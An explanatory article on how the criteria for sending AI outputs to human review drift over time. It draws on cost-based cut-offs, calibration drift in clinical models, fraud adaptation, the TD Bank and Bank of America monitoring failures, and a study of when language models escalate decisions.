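# How the criteria for sending AI outputs to human review change over time

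## How a pipeline decides which AI outputs a person reviews

Many organisations let an AI system handle most cases alone and have people check the rest, because people cannot review everything and most of the system's outputs are fine. Banks do this when they monitor transactions for money laundering, as do card companies that screen payments, platforms that moderate posts, and software teams that let a coding agent run some commands without asking.

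An *exception* is an AI output that goes to a person instead of taking effect, and *escalation* is sending it to that person. A *cleared item* is an output that takes effect without human review. The *escalation criteria* are everything that determines whether an output goes to a person, such as a risk score, a cut-off on that score, written rules, exclusions, and caps on volume.

Which outputs people review depends on more than a number in the pipeline's configuration, though operators often think of the criteria that way. It also depends on the model, the cases it receives, and the reviewers, who get tired or get used to what they see. As these change, people may after a year be reviewing quite different outputs from the ones the designers had in mind, even if nobody has changed the number.

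### The path of one output

Radar, a fraud-screening tool from the payments company Stripe, is one example. When a customer pays by card, Radar computes a risk score. In a sample record in Stripe's documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, the payment has a score of 68. Radar labels it "elevated" and puts it in the merchant's manual review queue.

A score may not be a probability. To use a fraud score of 68 in a calculation, for example, an operator has to know what share of payments with that score turn out to be fraudulent. Other scores are already probabilities, and these are *calibrated* if they match the actual rates, so that 5% of the items scored at 5% risk are wrong.

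Pipelines can apply rules in addition to the score. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives examples, including a rule that allows every payment from the merchant's own call centre and a rule that sends every prepaid-card payment over $1,000 to review. The order of the rules matters because a payment that matches an allow rule skips all the remaining ones. A $1,500 prepaid-card payment from the call centre would therefore never be checked against the review rule. Such exclusions are as much a part of the escalation criteria as the score is, but they are easy to forget because the payments they let through don't appear in the review queue.

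Then comes the cut-off, the value of the score at which escalation begins. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built a general-purpose review service around it, called Amazon Augmented AI. The customer picks a confidence threshold and the service sends people the predictions that fall below it. Customers can change the threshold "at any time", AWS explains, to balance accuracy against cost. The service can also pick a percentage of outputs at random, whatever their confidence, which AWS suggests as a way to audit the model. (The service still runs, but AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* gives 30 July 2026 as the date it closed to new customers.)

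Many pipelines hold the output until a reviewer opens it and makes a decision. Stripe instead charges the customer immediately and lets the merchant check the order for a bad payment afterwards.

Engineers also collect reviewers' decisions as *labels*, which they treat as the truth when they retrain the model or choose a new cut-off. Only reviewed items get labels, so the true outcome of an item cleared without review stays unknown unless a customer complains or an auditor happens to check it. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*.

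### The cost rule

Where should the cut-off be? Suppose that a review costs c_r, that an uncaught error costs c_w, and that reviewers are always right. Take an output that has probability p of being wrong. If the pipeline clears it, the expected loss is p × c_w. If a person reviews it, the loss is c_r either way, because the reviewer catches the error if there is one. Review is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when p × c_w ≥ c_r, which gives

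p ≥ c_r / c_w

If a company pays $2 for each review and loses $40 on every error it misses, its cut-off for review is a 2/40, or 5%, chance of error. An output with a 4% chance of being wrong carries an expected loss of $1.60, which is less than the cost of reviewing it. At 10%, the expected loss is $4, so a review pays for itself. At 5%, the company is indifferent, because twenty such outputs contain one error on average, and reviewing all twenty costs $40, the same as missing the error.

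The rule is more than half a century old. C. K. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, stated it for pattern recognition machines, such as those that read printed pages. Chow, who worked at IBM, gave the machine the option of withholding its answer. In the text that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, a rejected pattern goes to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". The machine names the most probable character if its probability is at least 1 − t and rejects the pattern otherwise. Chow tied the threshold t to three costs:

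t = (cost of a reject − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If a correct answer has zero cost, t equals c_r/c_w. Chow showed in 1957 that no other rule rejects fewer patterns for the same error rate.

Reviewers make mistakes, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds the expected cost of those mistakes to the price of a review. If the company's reviewers are right 98% of the time, and each error costs the same $40, a review costs $2 plus 2% of $40, or $2.80, and the cut-off rises to 7%. Review raises the whole system's accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the model on the escalated items, and it does harm if they are right less often. Beating the model on these items is easier than beating its overall accuracy, because they are the ones it does worst on.

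Some errors are also worse than others, so different outputs can need different cut-offs. Yu and colleagues tested their version of the rule on a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. In their main scenario, a missed hot day counts as 100 times as bad as a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If reviewers make no mistakes, the cut-off is 1% for days the classifier calls safe and 33% for days it calls hot.

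In the same experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error. It ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance). Routing by the classifier's confidence still did better, at 0.416 review-units a day against 0.567 (lower is better). With a cut-off at 1%, the trained model had to estimate very small probabilities accurately, and it had 1,195 examples to learn from. Routing at a fixed probability cut-off requires accurate estimates near that cut-off, which a good ranking does not guarantee.

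### Learning to defer

Chow's rule weighs the machine's uncertainty against a fixed penalty for handing the case over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the next decision-maker is better at some cases than others. They imagine a model that often fails to detect melanomas without pigment. A confidence rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. They proposed training the routing decision on the accuracy of the whole system, model and person together, and called this *learning to defer*. They proved that the older approach is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every item.

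Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert answers. The best rejector hands a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Joint training matters most when the classifier is too simple to be accurate on every kind of case. It can fit the classifier mainly to the cases the expert gets wrong, whereas training the classifier alone would fit it to all cases and might not make it accurate on either those cases or the rest.

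The method requires samples of the expert's past decisions. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most work on learning to defer treats the expert's reliability as fixed. They cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A rejector trained on the early readings would send too many cases to radiologists in the late morning. They propose giving the rejector a running record of whether the expert has recently been right. In operation, that record has gaps because the system learns about the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers.

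Learned routing does not stop the review criterion from changing, and it makes the criterion harder to inspect. A company can read a 5% cut-off directly, but a trained rejector's criterion lies in the model's parameters, and every retraining can change it. The same is true of language models that decide when to hand over a case.

### Four measures, and what a falling escalation rate can mean

Return to the company with the 5% cut-off. Its system produces 100,000 outputs a day, of which 1,000 are wrong, so the *base rate* of errors is 1%. The review team can handle 4,000 items a day. The pipeline escalates 3,000, within the team's capacity, and 600 of them are wrong. It clears the other 97,000, and 400 of those are wrong. Four measures describe the day:

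- The *escalation rate* is the share of all outputs that go to a person: 3,000 of 100,000, or 3%.
- *Queue precision* is the share of escalated items that did need correction: 600 of 3,000, or 20%.
- The *cleared-item error rate* is the share of cleared items that a competent reviewer would have corrected: 400 of 97,000, or 0.41%.
- The *share of errors caught* is 600 of 1,000, or 60%.

With perfect reviewers, the day costs $22,000, made up of $6,000 in reviews and $16,000 in missed errors. Reviewing nothing would cost $40,000 and reviewing everything $200,000, so the pipeline saves money even though it misses four errors in ten. The queue's precision of 20% is an average that includes items far riskier than 5%, while the cost rule concerns the items right at the cut-off. The 20% therefore doesn't mean that the 5% cut-off is too low.

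Suppose that some months later the escalation rate has fallen to 2%. Reviewers now see 2,000 items a day and find 400 errors among them. There are at least two possible explanations. The engineers may have improved the model, so that it makes 600 errors a day instead of 1,000. Or the model may still make 1,000 errors a day, while the score has become worse at identifying them.

| | At the start | Better model | Worse filter |
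|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per day | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Escalated items | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors found in the queue | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Escalation rate | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Queue precision | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors among cleared items | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Cleared-item error rate | 0.41% | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 67% | 40% |
| Daily cost | $22,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 |

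The review team can observe only the size of the queue, the number of errors in it, and the $4,000 spent on reviews, and these are the same in the last two columns. A manager who reports the drop as a saving may be right, but in the worse-filter case the company loses $6,000 a day more than at the start, and all of the added loss comes from items that nobody opened. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out how many cleared items are wrong.

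Chow's paper shows how to calculate the error rate from the scores alone, without identifying any errors, but the method works only if the stated probabilities are right. In the company's case, adding up the risk scores of the 97,000 items cleared on the first day would give an estimate of 400 errors. If the filter got worse because the scores now understate the risk, the sum understates the errors by the same amount, and the method fails when the company needs it. Chow proposed testing the assumptions behind the probabilities by comparing the calculated trade-off between errors and rejects with the observed one, but somebody has to find the errors to measure the observed trade-off.

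In tests, too, the review load is a poor guide to a model's quality. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a policy either accepted the verdict or escalated it to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%.

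### The parts that can shift

Several parts of the pipeline can change while the configuration page still shows 5%. The inputs can change, for example, when the company takes on a new kind of customer whose cases the system gets wrong more often.

The effective cut-off can change while the nominal one stays the same, because a given score can come to represent a different level of risk. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in a system's estimate of its own accuracy shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias, and that expected cost rises as the bias grows. If the company's scores are two percentage points too low, an output with a true risk of 7% scores 5%. The nominal 5% cut-off then works as a 7% cut-off, and outputs with a true risk between 5% and 7% go through without review.

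The cut-off can change because costs have changed or because the team cannot keep up. The *reviewer criterion*, which is how bad an item must look before a reviewer calls it bad, can also change, and it is not set anywhere in the software. Suppose the company's reviewers grow more lenient and approve 100 of the 600 wrong items in the queue. Recorded queue precision falls from 20% to just under 17%. The queue now appears to hold more false alarms, which is an argument for raising the cut-off, even though the items have not changed.

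Those 100 approvals also enter the training data as correct outputs. The next version of the model learns from them to give similar items a lower risk score, so fewer of those items reach a reviewer who might have judged them differently. A change that began with people has then altered both the labels and the score.

### Deliberate change and drift

Escalation criteria should still change when there is a good reason. If the price of a review rises from $2 to $3.20, the cost rule puts the cut-off at 8%, and the company should raise it. Suppose it does so on 1 March and records the old and new values, the reason and who made the decision. Anyone who later compares February's escalation rate with March's can see why the rates differ, and knows whom to ask if they think the decision was wrong.

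Suppose instead that the scores gradually shift until they understate risk by three percentage points. The effective cut-off is again 8% and the pipeline clears the same kinds of items, but the change has no specific date. This is called *drift*, meaning that the set of outputs people review changes without anyone deciding to change it.

Many changes to the criteria fall between deliberate decisions and drift. An engineer who installs a new version of the model makes a deliberate, well-documented change, but if nobody checks which outputs the 5% cut-off now selects, the change to the escalation criteria is still drift. A supervisor who raises the cut-off on a busy Friday and forgets to lower it again did make a decision about review, but without a record, a colleague who looks at the figures six months later cannot distinguish it from drift. A change can usefully be treated as deliberate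 if someone can point to a decision about which outputs people should see, with a date and a reason.

A recorded decision can be a bad one, and drift may by luck leave the company better off. But if something goes wrong after a recorded change, the company has an old value to go back to. With drift, the number on the configuration page hasn't changed, so the company has to use whatever cleared items it kept and checked to work out when the pipeline began to let more errors through.

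## Inputs that change while the rule stays fixed

A pipeline's inputs can change in several ways while its model and cut-off stay the same. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) classifies these changes by which part of the data changes. Here, X is the information a model receives about a payment, such as the amount and the age of the account, and y is whether the payment is fraudulent.

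- The *mix of inputs*, P(X), changes when December brings many more gift-card purchases, each as risky as before.
- The *base rate*, P(y), changes when a leak of card numbers doubles the amount of fraud, and the new fraud looks like the old.
- The *relation between input and correct answer*, P(y | X), changes when thieves start using long-standing accounts, so that payments which used to be safe no longer are.

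A change in the mix of inputs does the least damage to a fixed cut-off. Reviewers may get more work in December, but a score that was right for a gift-card purchase in November is still right. However, if the training data held very few such purchases, the model's scores for them may never have been right, and nobody had much reason to notice.

A change in the base rate makes the odds implied by every score wrong by about the same factor. Suppose fraud rises from 1% of payments to 2% but looks the same as before. The odds that any given payment is fraudulent roughly double. A payment that the model scores at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, now has odds of about 2 to 19, which is a risk of almost 10%. The 5% cut-off therefore works as a cut-off of almost 10% until someone applies a single correction to all the scores.

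When thieves move to long-standing accounts, no single correction to the scores works, because the scores become too low for those accounts but stay right for the others. Somebody has to find out which payments have become riskier.

### Why fraudsters imitate ordinary customers

Many changes in the inputs happen without anyone trying to evade the system. Tax and colleagues, at the travel site Booking.com, mention seasons, COVID-19 and updates to a shop's own website. They also describe a shop with one fraud model at login and another at payment. When engineers update the login model, even to improve it, it catches a different set of thieves. The payment model then receives a different population from the one it was trained on, which can make it less accurate.

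Fraudsters, however, change the relation between input and answer on purpose. When a shop blocks a payment, they change something and try again until one goes through. They then repeat what worked and drop most of what failed, so the share of attacks that go undetected gradually grows. They don't need to know anything about the model, because trial and error leads them to some combination of amount, account and timing that gets a low score. A low score usually means that the payment resembles those of honest customers.

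Suppose a shop handles 1,000 small payments a day from accounts more than three years old, and one of them is fraudulent. The model scores each payment at 0.1%. A group with stolen passwords then adds 60 such payments a day. Volume rises by 6%, as it might on a busy weekend, and each new payment looks ordinary. Now 61 of the 1,060 payments are fraudulent, or 5.8%, which is above a 5% cut-off for human review. The model still scores each one at 0.1%, so the pipeline clears them all.

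If the group had used new accounts or odd amounts, an engineer watching the inputs might have noticed. Tax and colleagues point out that until the true outcomes are known, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes is detectable only if the inputs also change. Fraud reports from card issuers can take weeks to arrive.

Fraudsters can't always disguise their attacks, because they control the model's inputs only indirectly, through what the website lets them do. A new attack can therefore produce unusual values. A redesigned checkout page can too, so a shop that sent every unusual payment to review would get many false alarms with each release. Tax and colleagues also write that there is little insight so far into how fraudsters adapt, so the speed of the change is less well understood than its mechanism.

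### A new transaction type

A fixed rule can miss more errors even when nobody is trying to evade it. The company described earlier, with 100,000 outputs a day, 3,000 escalations and 400 missed errors, launches instant transfers by phone, which soon make up 10,000 of the 100,000 items. Its engineers trained the model before the launch, when large amounts were the main warning sign. The new transfers are small, so the model gives nearly all of them low scores. Of the 10,000 transfers, 300 are wrong, but the model escalates only 50, including 15 of the wrong ones. The other 90,000 items are like those before the launch.

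| | At the start | Existing types now | New type | All items now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Escalated items | 3,000 | 2,700 | 50 | 2,750 |
| Errors found in the queue | 600 | 540 | 15 | 555 |
| Escalation rate | 3% | 3% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| Queue precision | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20.2% |
| Errors among cleared items | 400 | 360 | 285 | 645 |
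| Cleared-item error rate | 0.41% | 0.41% | 2.86% | 0.66% |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 60% | 5% | 46% |
| Daily cost | $22,000 | $19,800 | $11,500 | $31,300 |

The review team gets 250 fewer items a day, and its precision goes up slightly. The company saves $500 on reviews but loses another $9,800 to missed errors. Of the new transfers in the queue, 30% turn out to be wrong, which makes them look like the best-targeted items there. A manager who broke the escalation rate down by type would see that 0.5% of the new transfers are escalated, compared with 3% of everything else. The low rate is a reason to look further, but it would also be low if the new transfers were safer.

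All three kinds of change occur here. A tenth of the items are of a new type, the base rate has risen from 1% to 1.2%, and a small amount no longer indicates safety the way it did in the training data.

Reviewing the 9,950 new transfers that now clear would cost $19,900, more than the $11,400 cost of the errors among them. The company needs a score that identifies the risky ones. If the model did as well on the new transfers as on the old types, catching 60% of errors at 20% precision, it would escalate 900 of them, including 180 errors. The new type would then cost $6,600 a day instead of $11,500. The queue would grow to 3,600 items, still within the team's capacity of 4,000.

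### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a similar problem with Zelle, a service that lets people send each other money by phone. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD accepted as true, the bank's monitoring system had about 40 *scenarios*, or rules, such as a limit on how much a customer could deposit over several days. A transaction that met a scenario's conditions produced an alert, and an analyst decided whether the transaction was suspicious enough to take further. People had written these escalation criteria, and the system used no learned score, but the criteria could go out of date in the same way.

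From at least 2014 to late 2022, TD added no scenarios and made no substantive changes to the limits in its existing ones. It began offering Zelle in April 2017 and screened none of the payments before March 2020. In August 2020 it applied two existing wire-transfer scenarios to them, although suspicious wire transfers tend to be larger and fewer than suspicious Zelle payments. These scenarios raised an alert when a personal customer deposited more than $10,000 or transferred more than $9,000 within five days. Over Zelle, a personal customer could move no more than $10,000 in 30 days. The Department of Justice says the scenarios "captured activity that effectively could not occur through Zelle". Customers sent more than $75 billion through the service, almost all of it unmonitored. In July 2021 TD executives nevertheless told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises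 national banks, that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

Other criteria also went out of date. TD kept a current list of high-risk countries but effectively monitored only a subset, which nobody updated after 2013. Until at least December 2023, the subset left out the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, although employees had repeatedly found suspicious cash-machine activity involving such countries. In about 2011, the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. Starting in 2021, one money-laundering group deposited more than $122 million in cash in a single account without setting off an automated alert. The Department of Justice calculates that one of the missing scenarios would have produced about 161 alerts.

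The best-known figure from the case resulted instead from a decision by the bank. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, a short case summary, reports that 92% of transactions by number went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, a gap of about $18.3 trillion. By value, the unmonitored share was 74%. According to the summary, TD "intentionally excluded" these transactions. The bank began to restrict monitoring as early as 2008. After about 2011 it monitored no domestic ACH transfers (electronic payments between bank accounts, such as wages and bills), few checks, and no transfers between accounts at TD itself. Those payments were a mix of lower and higher risk, so the $18.3 trillion is not an estimate of laundered money. The three laundering networks in the case moved about $670 million.

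For more than a decade after the decision, TD did not systematically review whether the exclusions were still appropriate. In 2012 it raised its risk rating for domestic ACH transfers to medium, largely because it wasn't monitoring them, but an executive then rejected a proposal to start. Another employee pressed for monitoring in 2019 and 2020, without success.

The rest of the TD case appears to mix deliberate decisions with neglect. TD deliberately removed at least nine scenarios, and the Department of Justice says almost all of the few changes it made in this period were intended to reduce alerts. The cash scenarios that nobody switched back on and the country list that nobody updated look more like neglect. Zelle involved both. Nobody recalibrated the wire limits, but staff pointed out the gap, and in late 2021 managers working under a flat budget deliberately put the fix on hold because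 it was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need". TD is therefore good evidence that old rules stop fitting new products, but much weaker evidence that this happens without anyone knowing.

TD also did little *below-threshold testing*, in which a bank reviews items that fell just short of a limit to see whether it should have reported them. From 2018 through 2022, it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios this way.

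### Bank of America

Bank of America did run such tests and, according to regulators, left its cut-off unchanged. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) concerns the bank's brokerage, Merrill Lynch, which relied on the bank's monitoring software, Event Processor. The software grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Groups that scored 20 or more went to investigators. A group below 20 could still gain points if related events came in, but any event that reached 13 months without an investigation dropped out. The age limit was therefore also an escalation criterion, because it limited how long a slow pattern had to reach 20.

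The bank regularly sampled groups that scored below the cut-off of 20 to estimate how many would have led to a suspicious activity report, which US banks and brokers file with the government. From at least April 2020, the samples showed high rates for certain low-scoring groups, sometimes higher than for groups at or above the cut-off. The bank did not lower the cut-off until December 2023. A review of old groups then led Merrill to file many reports that it had missed.

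If some groups below a cut-off are more suspicious than groups above it, the score ranks them wrongly. Lowering the cut-off brings in those groups, along with any harmless ones with the same scores. The SEC doesn't explain why the rates were so high. Customers' behaviour may have changed after the bank settled on 20, or 20 may have been too high from the start. The order therefore shows that the bank kept a criterion despite its own test results, but not that changing inputs caused the high rates.

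Merrill settled without admitting the findings, and Bank of America told Private Banker International that it continually reviews and enhances its systems "to address evolving risks". The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) had already found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for when alerts should lead to an investigation. The bank neither admitted nor denied that finding. It did admit violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, in the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. That order covers January 2018 to July 2025. The OCC also fined the bank in October 2026. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the regulator found that the bank had known for years that it was failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity to investigators.

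The OCC's 2024 order requires TD Bank to test its rules and thresholds periodically and to document how it sets and adjusts them, including when it enters a new product or line of business. The bank must also identify what its automated system leaves out and set up manual checks for it. The OCC had told the bank in 2013 that it needed procedures for responding to market changes. According to the Department of Justice, TD drafted a procedure for developing new scenarios in 2017, the year it launched Zelle, but never finalised the procedure.

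## Confidence scores that become less accurate after deployment

Even if a pipeline's scores match the actual error rates at launch, the match may weaken afterwards. This is *calibration drift*.

### Measuring calibration

The basic tool is a *reliability table*. An analyst groups items by score and compares each group's average score with the share that turned out to be wrong. Here is one for the company with the 5% cut-off. Its scores are accurate at launch. A year later, every item is twice as likely to be wrong, but the scores haven't changed.

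| Score shown | Items per day | Average score | Wrong at launch | Wrong a year later | Share wrong a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 88,000 | 0.25% | 220 | 440 | 0.5% |
| 1% to 2.5% | 7,000 | 1.5% | 105 | 210 | 3% |
| 2.5% to 5% | 2,000 | 3.75% | 75 | 150 | 7.5% |
| 5% to 20% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 400 | 20% |
| 20% to 50% | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 800 | 80% |

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces such a table to one number:

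ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in band b − share wrong in band b|

Here n_b is the number of items in band b and N is the total. The company's ECE rises from 0 to 0.01, or one percentage point, even though every score is now half of what it should be. The increase is small because the formula weights each band by its size, and 88,000 of the 100,000 items are in the lowest band, where the gap is only a quarter of a percentage point.

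ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 language models state their own confidence, using ten bands of equal width, and noted that the results are sensitive to this choice. Ten equal bands would put all the company's items scored below 10% in one band, and the cut-off would fall in the middle of it. Scores that were too low on one side of the cut-off and too high on the other could then cancel out.

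The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It can be calculated without grouping predictions into bands, but it doesn't isolate calibration, because it also improves when a model gets better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For a company with a 5% cut-off, the rows just above and below 5% are more useful than any summary figure. The row below 5% is harder to fill in because it requires outcomes for items that nobody reviewed.

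### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Doubling every item's risk leaves the items in the same order, so the AUC hardly changes. The company's pipeline still catches 60% of errors, now 1,200 out of 2,000. Queue precision rises from 20% to 40%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the filter.

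But an item that shows 5% now has a true risk of 10%. The 2,000 items a day that score between 2.5% and 5% have true risks of 5% to 10%, with an average of 7.5%. The cost rule says that people should review them, and the pipeline clears them. They contain 150 errors, which cost $6,000. Reviewing all 2,000 would cost $4,000, so the stale scores lose the company $2,000 a day. The other 650 missed errors are in items whose true risk is still below 5%, and clearing those remains the cheaper choice. (Adding the 2,000 items would bring the queue to 5,000, more than the 4,000 the team can handle.)

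A constant bias in the score shifts the effective cut-off by the size of the bias. If the score understates the true risk r by b, it reaches the cut-off c only when r reaches c + b. If the score overstates risk, the effective cut-off moves down and people review items that aren't risky enough to justify review.

For each item between the intended and the effective cut-off, clearing costs r × c_w − c_r more than reviewing. With the company's costs, the difference is $0 when r is 5%, $1 at 7.5% and $2 at 10%. A larger bias lets through more items, and the additional ones are more likely to be wrong. If the 2,000 items are spread evenly between 5% and 10%, a bias of two percentage points costs $320 a day, which is small enough to go unnoticed in the accounts, and a bias of five points costs $2,000 a day.

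### The clinical record

Medicine has the longest record of calibration drift, partly because hospitals learn whether a patient died or was admitted even if no model flagged that patient. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) followed seven models, built from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, for nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but came to overpredict that risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and neural network models. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AUC stayed at about 0.75 while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

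EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. If the predictions at any given time were too high by the same proportion for all patients, a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 3.7% at the start of the period and 1.8% at the end.

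The COVID-19 pandemic produced a much faster change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from a widely used model made by the software company Epic, with the threshold fixed at 6, in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study did not measure accuracy. It is therefore evidence that workload can change under a fixed threshold, but not that the model's calibration drifted.

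More recent studies have compared predictions with outcomes. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to score more than five million patients a year for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original coefficients to patient data from 2016 to 2020. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first and last years, but the share of patients who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The AUC was stable, but the probabilities were inaccurate for the patients with the highest predicted risk. Kolla and colleagues found little drift before the pandemic.

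Several of the agency's offices treat the top tenth of scores as high risk. A percentile cut-off always selects the same share of patients, so the minimum risk for selection changes with the population. Among the selected patients, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false positives rose by an estimated 18,288. The model still selected about 48% of all patients who were admitted or died, as in 2016, so the fall in precision mainly reflects the lower base rate. Correcting the probabilities without changing their order would leave the same patients in the top tenth.

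*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One is an escalation pipeline in the sense used here, because it estimates which inpatients will need intensive care within a day and lists those above a threshold for ward staff. In its first six months, its AUC, which measures ranking ability, slipped from 0.82 to 0.81, while its *calibration slope* fell from 1.01 to 0.88. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower value means that predictions are too extreme. After that, the AUC averaged 0.78 and the slope 0.71. Someone who monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Calibration does not always deteriorate first, though. The AUC of a radiology system in the study fell much more, from 0.86 to 0.79, while its slope ended at 0.89.

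Loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. In the two acute-care systems, the missing or late data were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished paperwork. These are associations in four systems, but a causal link is plausible because a model with less information about a patient produces a different score for the same condition.

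Two survey-based studies found a similar pattern over longer periods. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, applied a score from 2015, unchanged, to four later surveys of US students. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated average risk in three of the four surveys. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss built on 2016 data. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ECE had risen from 0.007 to 0.035. Observed cases were 79% of the number predicted.

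In nearly all of these clinical studies, the scores eventually overstated risk. A fixed probability cut-off would then send too many items to human review, the opposite of what happens to the company in the example. The studies are good evidence that probabilities become inaccurate while ranking stays reliable, but weaker evidence that drift will usually hide errors.

### Language models that make the escalation decision

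A language model's confidence can be too high, which is more dangerous than being too low. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared models' answers in English with their answers to the same items in other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average and confidence by only 1.8, so a confidence threshold chosen on English items lets through more errors in other languages. The scores also became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. To restore 95% accuracy among the answers that pass the threshold, an operator would have to cut the share that passes from 85% in English to 73% across languages, and to 60% in Tamil.

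In some pipelines, the language model itself decides whether to act or to ask a person, so part of the cut-off is inside the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured where it lies for eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. Their tasks came from records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth set, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a robustness check.

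In each trial, the model first read a description of a case and made a prediction. The prompt usually included a *signal*, a sentence on how accurate a simple rule had been for such cases. One signal was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could then compare cases with different accuracy figures and plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy, usually from 250 scenarios per condition.

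In their formal definition, a model escalates when its estimated chance of being right is below a threshold, so a higher threshold means more escalation. (The paper's introduction states this the other way round.) They fitted a straight line to each model's results and defined the model's *implicit threshold* as the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation. Subtracting this threshold from 100% gives the equivalent cut-off on the risk of error.

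| Model | Implicit threshold | Equivalent risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 19% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 15% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The values above 100% arise because the fitted line for these two models is still above 50% escalation at 100% accuracy and crosses 50% only if extended further. These values indicate a strong tendency to escalate, but they are not meaningful as probabilities because no prediction can be more than 100% accurate.

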